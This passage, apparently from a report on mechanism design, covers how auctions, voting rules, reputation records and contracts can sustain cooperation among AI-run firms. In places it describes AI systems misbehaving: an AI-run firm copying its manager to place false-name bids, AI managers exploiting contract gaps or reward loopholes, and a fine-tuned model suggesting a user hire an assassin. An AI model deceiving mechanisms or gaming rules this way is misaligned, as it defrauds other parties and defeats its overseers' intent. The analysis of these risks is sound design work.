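But the 1.6 has to go to somebody outside the group, or to nobody, because sharing it among the firms would give them a reason to underreport. Suppose firms 2 to 5 each received 0.4. Firm 4 could then report 0 instead of 1. The firms would still build the facility, but firm 1's charge would rise to 2.6 and firm 4's share to 0.65. If all four tried this, the reports would add up to 11 and the firms would not build the facility.

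Voluntary participation also fails, because firms 3, 4 and 5 each pay more than the facility is worth to them. They would leave if they could, and the other two firms together value it at only 11. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says efficient provision of public goods (goods that one party can use without leaving less for others) may require "substantial departures" from unanimous decision-making, such as taxes on the users.

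The mechanism is also not stable against groups, even though it is stable against individual firms. If firm 2 reported 5.6 instead of 4, firm 1's extra charge would disappear at no cost to firm 2, and the two firms could easily agree to this in private.

### Choosing without money

The limits are tighter when the parties can't pay one another. Suppose the five firms must choose one of three security standards, X, Y or Z, and the standard with the most votes wins. Two firms vote for X and two for Y, and the firms have agreed that Y, the current standard, wins ties. The fifth firm likes Z best, then X, then Y. If it votes honestly for Z, the tie goes to Y, its last choice. It does better by misrepresenting its preferences and voting for X, which then wins.

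Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a voting rule can make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone only if it makes one party a dictator, whose favourite wins whatever the others want. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, from at least three options that could all win, when the parties may rank the options in any order.

The theorem doesn't apply when one of its assumptions fails. With only two options, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The VCG mechanism avoids the theorem because it uses money, and firms always prefer to pay less, so they can't hold many of the rankings that the theorem allows. A designer can sometimes also avoid the theorem by replacing a choice among packages with a choice of one number. Suppose the firms are choosing how many security audits to hold each year, and each wants the total to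 be as close as possible to its own ideal. They can adopt the median of the ideals they report. If their ideals are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, they hold 4 audits. The firm that wants 7 can't raise this by reporting 100, and reporting less than 4 could only lower it.

### Why some good deals fail

Suppose one firm could pay another to repair a security flaw. The repair is worth *v* to the buyer and costs the seller *c*, and each knows only its own figure. They should make the deal whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

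Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under the following conditions, no mechanism can ensure that a buyer and a seller trade exactly when the buyer's private value exceeds the seller's private cost. The value and the cost are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a known range, with the two ranges overlapping. Both parties care only about their average gain, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. The result holds even if the mechanism only has to meet the weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility.

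Suppose a coordinator charged the buyer the seller's cost, *c*, and paid the seller the buyer's value, *v*, whenever *v* was greater. Neither trader's own report affects the price it faces, so neither has a reason to lie. But each trader gains *v* − *c*, while the deal creates that amount only once, so an outsider has to supply the other *v* − *c*. If *v* and *c* are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the subsidy is 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every truthful and efficient rule needs at least that much.

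Without a subsidy, the best feasible rule in this uniform case allows a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The likelihood of a gap of size *d* is proportional to 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is proportional to the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) over the gaps at which the parties trade. The integral is 1/6 if they make every worthwhile deal (gaps from 0 to 1) and 9/64 under this rule (gaps from 1/4 to 1), which is about 84% as much. The rule prevents 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

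Ordinary bargaining can do as well as this. Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 then asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Asking for slightly more than its cost is still worth the risk to the seller, because it loses only deals that would have earned it almost nothing and gets a higher price on the rest.

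A private platform that brokers trades may do worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximising broker allows trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. The expected gain, by the same integral, is then 1/12, half of what is possible.

Each of the theorem's conditions is necessary. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either may refuse, then produces every worthwhile deal, because a deal is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. A fixed price also works if both know from the start that the buyer's value is above the seller's cost. The loss shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers, where no one trader has much influence on the price. But the most important negotiations often have few parties and a lot of uncertainty. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset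 Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) uses the theorem as its starting point for analysing negotiations over several things at once, with patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements as examples.

### Good rules with bad equilibria

Even when a good equilibrium exists, the parties may not reach it. In the same price-naming game, the seller could always ask for 1 and the buyer always offer 0. They would never trade, yet neither could gain by changing its price alone. The revelation principle doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, which may have others.

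Maskin's implementation problem is to design rules under which every equilibrium is good. His lecture gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They know whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, but the authority doesn't. It wants to choose oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, which gives each consumer their second choice or better. Their rankings, from best to worst, are as follows.

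| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| **State 2** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

If the authority asks them which state it is and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice always answers "state 2", because she prefers gas to oil in both states. Bob always answers "state 1", because he prefers oil to gas in both. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and is wrong half the time. It does better by letting Alice choose a row and Bob a column in this table.

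| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice chooses bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice then chooses top because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then chooses right because he prefers gas to nuclear power. In each state, the only equilibrium is the outcome the authority wants.

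This is possible only for goals that have what Maskin calls monotonicity. If a monotonic goal selects an outcome in one state, it must also select it in any other state where nobody ranks that outcome lower against any alternative than they did in the first. Without this property no mechanism can work, because the strategies that led to the outcome in the first state are still an equilibrium in the second, since nobody has gained a new reason to depart from them. With at least three parties, monotonicity is also enough, provided the goal selects any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. This condition holds when the parties are dividing up money, because no two of them rank the same division first.

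The task is easier with more firms, which is unusual in game theory. A mechanism has to punish whichever firm departs from the intended strategy, and with only two firms it may be hard to tell which one did. With five, if four comply, it is clear that the fifth is the one that departed.

In the stag hunt version of the precaution game, a guarantee can remove the bad equilibrium in which all five firms defect. Suppose a guarantor promises 3.5 to any firm that complies when another doesn't. After paying 3 for the precaution, a complying firm gets 0.5 even if the others defect, and 2 if they all comply, while a defecting firm always gets 0. Full compliance becomes the only equilibrium, and the guarantor pays nothing. But if one AI manager forgets the precaution, the guarantor owes the other four firms a total of 14, so it needs reserves for its promise to be believed.

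In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that equilibrium selection will be a central problem once many AI systems adapt to one another and to people. They think the usual danger is reaching a bad equilibrium rather than finding none, and that details such as when and how widely a system is released may determine which equilibrium a society reaches. Their support is mainly theory and examples from pricing and trading algorithms, so the argument is more a warning to designers than a forecast.

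### What copying does to an auction

The results so far assume a fixed number of parties. An AI-run firm can change that number by copying its AI manager and entering a mechanism under several identities, which is known as a false-name attack.

Suppose a regulator uses the VCG mechanism to auction two licences. A rival values the pair at 10 and a single licence at nothing. An AI-run firm values the pair at 6. If the AI-run firm bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 6, the value the AI-run firm loses.

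Instead, the AI-run firm enters as two false bidders, each offering 10 for one licence. Their offers add up to 20, so they beat the rival. The mechanism charges each bidder the difference between what the others would get without it and what they get with it. Without one of the false bidders, the others would get licences worth 10 to them, whether both went to the rival or one went to the remaining false bidder. With it, the others still get 10, because the remaining false bidder has its licence. Each false bidder therefore owes 0. The firm wins both licences and pays nothing, the regulator loses 6 in revenue, and the licences go to a firm that values them at 4 less than its rival does.

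*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that such attacks can go wrong. Here, if a third firm valued a single licence at 5, each false bidder would have to pay 5, and the AI-run firm would spend 10 on licences worth 6 to it. Cautious bidders might avoid offers so far above what they can afford, but some attacks don't need such offers. In an example from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival values the pair at 12. The bidder pays 12 under one name but only 10 under two, with each name truthfully bidding 7 for one good and paying 5.

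Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction rule for several goods can be both efficient and false-name-proof, meaning that every bidder does best by bidding truthfully under one name. Their argument works with the licences too:

- Suppose two separate firms each value one licence at 9, and the rival still values the pair at 10. An efficient rule gives the two firms a licence each. Either could have won by reporting just over 1, so a truthful rule can't charge it more than about 1.
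- Now suppose one firm values each licence at 9 and the pair at 18. The rule can't charge it more than about 2 for the pair, or it would split into two bidders.
- Then the firm that values the pair at 6 can claim to value it at 18 and get it for about 2. It gains 4 by lying, and the rival, who should have won, gets nothing.

Protecting an auction against false-name bids can greatly reduce the value it guarantees. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) reports a result by Iwasaki and colleagues that, under a minor condition, a false-name-proof rule for *m* goods can't guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value, which is two-thirds for two licences and one-fifth for nine. Selling everything as one bundle to the highest bidder guarantees 1/*m*. These are worst cases, and a rule may do much better on average. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name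 Bids* (2000), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara designed a false-name-proof rule that produced more value in simulations than always selling one bundle.

The unmodified VCG mechanism is safe in some settings. Yokoo and colleagues show that bidders can't profit from false names if a new group of bidders always adds less value the more bidders there already are. This condition holds, for example, when the seller offers identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. It fails in the licence auction because the rival needs both licences. A designer can therefore remove much of the danger by not selling goods that are useful only together, where that is possible. Identity registers, which tie each bidder to a known owner, would address the copying itself.

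### Letting computers look for rules

The VCG mechanism is also hard to run because it requires finding the exactly efficient allocation. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* notes that this becomes intractable as the number of goods grows. With 20 licences, there are already more than a million possible bundles.

Automated mechanism design uses computers to find rules suited to a particular problem. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began this line of research in 2002. The designer lists the values each party might have, how likely they are, and the goal. A program then picks an outcome and payments for every combination of reports so that no party gains by reporting a false value. Five firms with two possible values each give 32 combinations, but with ten possible values each there are 100,000. To handle larger problems, in 2019 Paul Dütting and colleagues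 trained neural networks to act as auctions and penalised them for whatever a bidder could gain by lying. These auctions are only approximately truthful, so a capable AI bidder might still find ways to gain by lying.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points to a deeper limit. Such programs search only among rules of the form the designer supplies, for the kind of participants the designer describes. If the designer assumes that every bidder is a separate firm, the program won't test its rules against a firm that bids under several names.

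Gurney and Morstatter argue that most familiar institutions contain assumptions of this kind, because people developed them for people. A service contract treats the provider's identity, skill, duty to perform, liability and right to payment as belonging together. That makes sense when skill takes years to acquire and can't be separated from the person who has it. An AI agent's skill can be copied in moments without the agent's bank account or obligations, so designers can assign each of these separately.

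Their simulation compares three ways of treating a copy. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning software carry out 64 tasks for eight customers. In the first version, each copy is a new supplier that owns its skill and earns its own pay. In the second, the original provider licenses the copy, a temporary program with no account does the work, and the provider gets paid. In the third, the copy is a successor that inherits its source's commitments but not its money, and the whole family of copies shares each duty until one performs it. The software does the same work in all three versions, but the first and third end with 40 economic participants and the second with 24.

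If the licence auction's rules treated a copy as extra capacity for an existing bidder, the AI-run firm's second bidder wouldn't count as a bidder, but somebody would still have to detect that it was a copy. Gurney and Morstatter say that their simulation tests neither incentives nor efficiency, so it is no evidence that any of the three arrangements would work among firms trying to exploit them. They also accept that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that those institutions are suited to more than human limits.

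## Cooperation through repeated dealings and reputation

Fines, taxes and auction payments all need someone to collect them. Firms that expect to keep dealing with one another can sometimes do without a collector, because they can punish a firm that cheats by refusing to cooperate with it later. The threat works only if later dealings are worth enough to the cheating firm and the others find out what it did.

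### When the future is worth more than cheating

Suppose the five firms play the precaution game every month. Each complies until any firm defects, and then all five defect for good. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. A firm that keeps complying gets 2 every month, while a firm that defects gets 4 once and then 0.

Whether a firm does better by complying or cheating depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of payoff next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and includes the chance that dealings end. For example, if a firm would accept 0.99 now in place of 1 next month, and has a 95% chance of still being on the network by then, its δ is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. A payoff of 2 every month is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). When δ is at least 1/2, this is at least the 4 a firm would get by cheating, so no firm gains by cheating. The threat to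 stop complying is also believable, because once the other four firms have stopped, the fifth does best to stop too.

Most established firms would pass this test easily if their managers respond to such calculations. For AI managers, only experiments can show whether they do. A firm that is about to close would fail the test, since its δ is close to 0. A known end date for the whole network is worse, because all five firms would defect in the last month. Defecting in the month before would then not lose them any future cooperation, so they would defect in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

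A permanent breakdown is a poor punishment when managers make mistakes. If each firm accidentally misses the precaution 2% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance each month that at least one does, so cooperation lasts about ten months on average. A two-month breakdown still deters cheating at a δ of 0.9, because a firm that cheats gains 2 at once but has discounted losses of 1.8 and 1.62 over the next two months. At the same error rate, the network would cooperate about 84% of the time.

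### The folk theorem and the outcomes it permits

Full compliance is only one of the outcomes that such threats can sustain. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the field, gives the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. Suppose every player sees everything the others do. Take any average payoffs that the players could produce between them, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them those payoffs. (The set of such payoffs must also have full dimension, which it does in the precaution game.)

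In the precaution game, the others can hold a firm down to 0 by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible outcome that gives each firm more than 0. In one such outcome, four firms always comply and get 1 each, while the fifth never complies and gets 4. If one of the four stopped complying, it would get 3 once and then 0, so the arrangement holds when δ is at least 2/3. The same kind of threat could make all five firms comply and also pay 1.9 a month for a worthless certificate. Each would be left with 0.1 a month, which is better than getting 4 once and then 0 if δ is at least 0.975. Rival sellers can keep prices high in the same way, as pricing algorithms did in experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite.

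Patience therefore makes good outcomes possible without making them likely, because the firms could still settle on a bad equilibrium. A designer with no power to punish can still help by publishing a standard that defines a breach and says how the other firms should respond to one.

### Slow detection and fast firms

So far, the firms have learned of each breach before the next month's decision. But a firm may be able to skip a precaution inside its own systems for much longer before the others notice. If a breach goes unnoticed for *L* months, the cheat gets 4 in each of them and 0 afterwards, which is worth 4(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ). Complying is worth 2/(1 − δ), so a firm does at least as well by complying when δ^*L* is at least 1/2.

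| Periods before detection (*L*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest δ that sustains compliance** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Random inspections work slightly better than a fixed delay of the same average length. If inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat each month, they take three months on average, but the threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.79 for a fixed three-month delay. The threshold is lower because inspectors catch some cheats almost at once, when the punishment counts most.

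AI-run firms make decisions more often than people do, but this doesn't make cooperation easier if detecting a defection takes a fixed time *D*. Wolitzky writes the discount factor as δ = e^(−*r*Δ), where *r* is the rate at which a player discounts the future and Δ is the time between decisions. Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1, but they also increase the number of periods before detection, *L* = *D*/Δ. The two effects cancel, because δ^*L* = e^(−*rD*), which doesn't depend on Δ.

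For cooperation to be stable, cheating must be detected within the time over which a firm discounts future profits by half. If that time is a year, the deadline is a year whether the firm makes decisions every month or every second. Faster decisions don't make cooperation more stable unless detection speeds up too. They can make it less stable if a fast cheat can take more in total before anyone notices.

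Detection also has to identify the firm responsible. Suppose the members of a network see only the total number of intrusions across the network each month. One firm's lapse may be noticeable in the total if there are five firms, but with thousands it can't be distinguished from random variation, and the threat to punish everyone after a bad month gives each firm very little reason to comply. Wolitzky reports a result from his work with Takuo Sugaya for settings where each player's actions are somewhat noisy. If *N* players learn *K* yes-or-no facts each period, incentives vanish when (1 − δ)*N* is large compared with *K*. A network that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as much information to give its members the same incentives.

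### Punishment by strangers

Many firms rarely deal with the same partner twice, so a victim of cheating may never get a chance to retaliate. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sometimes deter cheating even if each member knows only what has happened to itself. A member that meets a cheat defects against everyone from then on. Its later partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the member that cheated first. The number of defectors grows exponentially at first, so this happens fairly quickly even in a large community.

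Kandori's proof assumes a fixed community of patient players who never make mistakes. Glenn Ellison later showed that the scheme can withstand rare errors if players occasionally restart cooperation. But neither version works if a few members always defect, as an AI-run firm with a faulty manager easily could. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each member of a large anonymous community has even a small independent chance of always defecting, cooperation collapses however patient the rest are. A community can hardly tell 20 constant defectors from 21, so another firm can start defecting without changing how the others behave.

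Recognising one's partners helps only if (1 − δ)*N* is small, meaning that each pair meets often. With δ at 0.99, it is 0.05 for five firms but 10 for a thousand. If partners can also tell each other what they have heard about everyone else, only (1 − δ) log *N* has to be small, and for a thousand firms it is about 0.07. A study of rural western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, which Wolitzky cites, is consistent with this. Ethnically mixed areas had worse-maintained wells, and their school committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with fees. Miguel and Gugerty think that sanctions work within ethnic groups because members share information. Their evidence is a correlation, although experiments in Kampala suggest the same.

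### What a record has to contain

Kandori's other main result uses public labels instead of gossip. A player that cheats gets a bad label, and so does any partner that fails to punish it. With these labels, a folk theorem holds even though partners keep changing, but the model doesn't specify who would keep the labels or what they would need to know.

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) studied how much information players need to sustain cooperation. In their model, players in a very large population meet at random, and newcomers with blank records replace those who leave. Partners see only each other's records. A first-order record depends only on what its owner did, while a second-order record also depends on what each partner did to the owner.

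Context matters because punishing a cheat usually means defecting against it, which looks the same as cheating on a first-order record. In the two-firm precaution game, defecting gains 2 and does the same damage to a firm's own record whatever the partner does. A firm willing to cooperate with one partner is therefore equally willing to cooperate with any other, and has no definite reason to treat cheats worse. Clark and colleagues prove that everyone always defects in such a game, provided that each player must strictly prefer its prescribed action and no pair settles on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. First-order records can support full cooperation in games closer to the stag hunt, where cheating gains less against a partner that cooperates than against one that defects.

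Second-order records solve this problem. Firms in good standing cooperate with each other, and both partners defect whenever either is in bad standing. A firm loses its good standing if it defects against a partner that cooperated, but not if its partner also defected. If firms stay long enough and the records contain few errors, these rules can sustain any action that gives every firm more than the minimum the others could force on it.

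Airbnb lets users look up the feedback a partner has left about others, which is a form of second-order information. eBay's records are first-order, but its ratings still influence how sellers behave, probably because buyers can punish a bad seller by declining to buy. First-order records can be enough when a firm would gain nothing by punishing an honest partner in the same way. A network of firms could copy this by letting members refuse a deal and recording refusals separately from breaches.

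### Records that firms can erase

These results assume that a firm can't alter its own record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) drops this assumption. After each dealing, a player sees the mark their action produced and decides whether to keep it. Partners see the marks that remain, but not how many dealings there have been. Under these conditions, players who stay in the game long enough almost always defect, however patient they are.

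A player that can delete every bad mark can't end up worse off, so it cooperates only if doing so could improve its record. Once a better record would no longer help, it stops cooperating. In a long-lived population, either most players have reached this point or they approach it so slowly that they seldom cooperate. Medium lifespans allow some cooperation when a player gains more by cheating against a cooperator than against another cheater. In the two-firm precaution game, where the gain is 2 in both cases, no lifespan allows cooperation, at least in equilibria that hold up under small private differences in payoffs.

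A few dishonest firms can make it hard for any firm to build a reputation. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that sells to a series of customers. An honest firm always supplies high quality and deletes nothing from its record. An opportunistic firm may supply low quality and then remove the evidence, for instance by bribing or threatening a reviewer, if this costs less than supplying high quality. Customers expect honest firms to have long records, so they distrust any firm with a short one. If firms last long enough, trust builds so slowly that an opportunistic firm gains almost nothing from its reputation, even if such firms are rare.

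Networks that rely on logs stored on a firm's own servers are prone to this problem. It would be safer for each partner to file its own copy with a third party at the time of the deal. Publishing the total number of deals would also help, because gaps in the records would then be visible.

### Returning under a new name

A firm that can't delete its record may still be able to abandon it by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a news report about a woman who faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group drove her out, she joined others and told new stories.

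The model uses the payoffs of the two-firm precaution game, divided by two. Players meet at random, and each period newcomers replace a fraction α of them. If names are permanent, one period of punishment is enough to deter cheating. A player that cheats must cooperate in its next meeting while its partner defects. On the original scale, it gains 2 by cheating and then gets −2 instead of 2, so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. Punishing it with a permanent breakdown of cooperation requires the same minimum δ and does far more damage.

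If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment, so the others have to treat newcomers worse than veterans. Friedman and Resnick describe an equilibrium in which newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans who often defect against them. They prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of the players leave each period, this equilibrium wastes α/(2 − α) of the gains from cooperation, which is about 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth do. Making AI-run firms easy to set up could therefore raise turnover and waste more of the gains.

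A network could charge for new names instead. Suppose it expels a cheat after one period, and the cheat can return under a new name for a fee *F*. The cheat gains 2 now and pays *F* next period, so the fee deters it if δ*F* is at least 2. At a δ of 0.9, *F* must be at least 2.22. If detection takes three periods, the cheat's gains have a present value of 5.42, and *F* must be at least 7.43.

Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee. For a firm that plans to stay indefinitely, membership is worth 20 at this discount factor, so a fee of 2.22 is 11% of that value. A firm with business for only one period would earn 2, which is less than the fee, so it would not join. At a fee of 7.43, joining makes sense only for firms that expect to stay at least five periods. The network could share the fees among existing members, but Friedman and Resnick point out that some might then stay just to collect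 them. Differences in wealth are harder to deal with, because a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor but honest firms.

Probation makes newcomers wait instead of paying. A returning cheat that is shut out for one period loses 1.8, which is less than it gained, so the probation has to last two periods. An honest newcomer then loses 3.8, compared with 2.22 under the fee, and nobody receives what it loses. Friedman and Resnick similarly find that dues paid to veterans are more efficient than starting newcomers at low stakes. A bond that firms forfeit for cheating would cost honest firms less, because they get it back, but somebody would have to decide who forfeits.

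Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each party a single name for a given field of activity, and cryptography lets it certify the name without learning whose it is. Everyone then defects against parties without such a name. This restores nearly full cooperation without penalizing honest newcomers. For AI-run firms, the names would have to belong to owners, as in a register against false-name attacks, and owners must not be able to get more names by setting up shell companies.

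### When to clear a record

If firms can't escape their records, it matters more how long a bad mark lasts. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) examines a rule under which a player loses its good standing once its record shows a fixed number of defections, some of which may be recorded by mistake. Almost every player that stays long enough ends up in bad standing. For example, if 2% of honest dealings produce a false mark and three marks are the limit, an honest firm keeps its good standing for 150 dealings on average. That many dealings could take years for a firm run by people and a day for one run by AI. Raising the limit helps honest firms, but it also lets a firm with a clean record cheat several times before it loses its good standing.

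Letting marks expire avoids some of these problems. A mark should last just long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, that takes two periods of exclusion if every breach is detected, and three if only half are. Much longer exclusions add little deterrence and give the firm more reason to look for a new name. Marks should expire on a fixed schedule, because letting firms buy early removal would recreate the situation in Pei's model.

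The right rule is less clear when an owner replaces the AI manager. If replacing the manager clears the record, an owner can escape a bad one by updating the software, just as it could by changing the firm's name. But if the old record still applies in full, the owner has less reason to replace a faulty manager. One compromise would be to keep the record with the owner but shorten the exclusion once an outside inspector has tested the replacement.

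### Signs that a reputation system is failing

Near-perfect ratings are a warning sign when the operator receives complaints through other channels. Pei cites a finding by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis that 99.3% of reviews on eBay were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. Possible explanations include bribes, threats and fear of retaliation. Wolitzky describes a study of eBay trades in 2006 and 2007 in which the two parties' ratings were highly correlated and sellers often rated buyers soon after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers and moved to a system in which only sellers are rated.

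Other signs depend on the age of the firms. If the oldest firms with the best records cheat more than newer ones, they may have nothing left to gain from their reputations, as in Pei's model. If honest firms drift into bad standing as they age, the limit is too strict for the error rate. A burst of registrations after each round of expulsions suggests that cheats are registering again. A fall in the number of small or short-lived newcomers suggests that the fee or probation is too harsh.

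The most direct test is to inspect a random sample of dealings and compare the results with the public records. If inspectors find breaches in 5% of dealings and the records show 0.5%, nine in ten breaches are missing from the records. At that rate, even a permanent breakdown after each recorded breach would deter cheating only if δ were above 0.91.

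## Cooperation through contracts, mediators and readable code

Reputation can't restrain a firm that is about to close, and it does little when most breaches go unrecorded. Firms in either situation could still cooperate if each could bind itself before acting. They could sign a contract that charges whoever defaults, let a mediator act for all of them, or let one another read the code that makes their decisions. Each of these can make compliance an equilibrium even if the firms play the precaution game only once.

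### A contract that needs every signature

Suppose the five firms draft a contract that requires each to take the precaution and makes any firm that doesn't pay 2.5, split among the other four. The contract takes effect only if all five sign. A firm would then gain 2 by skipping the precaution but pay 2.5, so it does better by complying whatever the others do. All five comply and get 2 each. If any firm refuses to sign, they all return to the original game and get 0. Signing therefore brings a firm 2 if the other four sign and makes no difference otherwise.

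Much of this depends on the rule that everyone must sign. If the contract bound only the firms that signed it, and four had signed, the fifth would get 4 by staying out and 2 by joining. AI developers or states often have to settle for such partial coalitions when they make agreements. But requiring everyone to sign also gives every firm a veto. The last firm to sign could demand most of the 8 that the other four stand to gain between them.

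The charge has to rise if some defaults go unnoticed. If inspectors catch half of all defaults, it must be more than 4. Sharing the money among the other firms also gives them a reason to make false accusations, since at the original charge each receives 0.625 whenever an inspector finds a firm in default. Paying the money to somebody outside the network would be safer.

### Contracts among learning agents

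*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies this idea to AI agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent proposes a contract, which is a list of reward transfers that depend on what the agents do. Any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers change the reward they get for each action.

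In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5, so a lone defector and its victim both end up with −1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, and both agents prefer to sign because they would each get −2 without a contract.

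Two earlier methods, gifts and commitments to an action, were weaker. Agents that can give each other rewards have no reason to keep a promise to do so, and gifts don't change the equilibria of a game. Agents that can commit to an action will do so only if the action leaves them better off without payment. *Get It in Writing* illustrates this with the game Cleanup, where agents earn rewards by eating apples. The apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. No agent would commit to cleaning, but one might well accept a payment for each piece of waste it removes.

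Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if everyone can see the whole game and the contract can specify any transfer in any situation, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it doesn't rely on threats that a party would not want to carry out.) The agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain, because it need only offer the others what they would get without a contract. In the precaution game, a firm with the sole right to propose could charge each of the others a signing fee of 2, which would leave it with 10 and the others with 0. The result fails if more than one agent can propose, since an agent may then do something wasteful to improve its position before a rival makes an offer. A designer who wants a fairer split can cap the transfers, though this may reduce the total reward.

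The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size, while agents that trained separately or could only give gifts did not. In Cleanup, a harder game, a standard learning method did poorly with four or eight agents, probably because the agents settled on bad contracts before they had learned how to respond to good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on randomly drawn contracts first and let them choose contracts afterwards. In the more complex games, these agents nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game with so much food that there was hardly a dilemma.

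These results leave out writing and enforcing the terms, which are two difficult parts of real contracting. The researchers wrote each contract's terms by hand, so the agents only chose the size of a payment. Transfers were automatic, so no agent could break a contract. In a real case, somebody has to show that a firm defaulted and then collect the money. Nobody can collect if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets for a fine or damages award to deter it. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) note in *Position* that later researchers have used contracts to coordinate AI agents. The CoopEval benchmark compares contracts with other mechanisms on language models.

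### Gaps in contracts and in an AI's goals

An incomplete contract doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some things the parties can see are hard to prove to a court. Suppose the firms' contract requires each of them to install every security update within two days. A firm could install an update on time and then switch off the part that slows down its payments.

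A larger charge can make up for defaults that go undetected, but a firm can still pay nothing by defaulting in a way the contract doesn't cover. This is why economists who study incomplete contracts, such as Oliver Hart, ask who should have the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. The firms could give that right to an arbitrator, who would judge whether an act defeats the purpose of the precaution even if the contract doesn't mention it.

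Like a contract, an AI system's goal can't cover every situation, because its developer can't foresee them all. The system may therefore get a high reward by doing things the developer would have ruled out. Training can also have effects that nobody specified. Hadfield and Koh cite a language model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

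A contract between AI-run firms can fail both because the firms left a gap in it and because an owner gave the AI manager a goal that gives it a reason to look for gaps. "Minimise costs without breaching the contract" is such a goal. A human manager with the same instruction might hold back from exploiting a gap out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, but it would be unwise to count on either in an AI manager.

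### A mediator that acts for the firms

A mediator is a third party that acts for those who choose to delegate to it. It follows a published rule that states what it will do for every possible group of delegators. In the theory of Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, the mediator has no other power, so it can't force a firm to delegate or fine one that refuses. Each firm decides whether to delegate or act for itself, and an equilibrium of this new game is called a mediated equilibrium.

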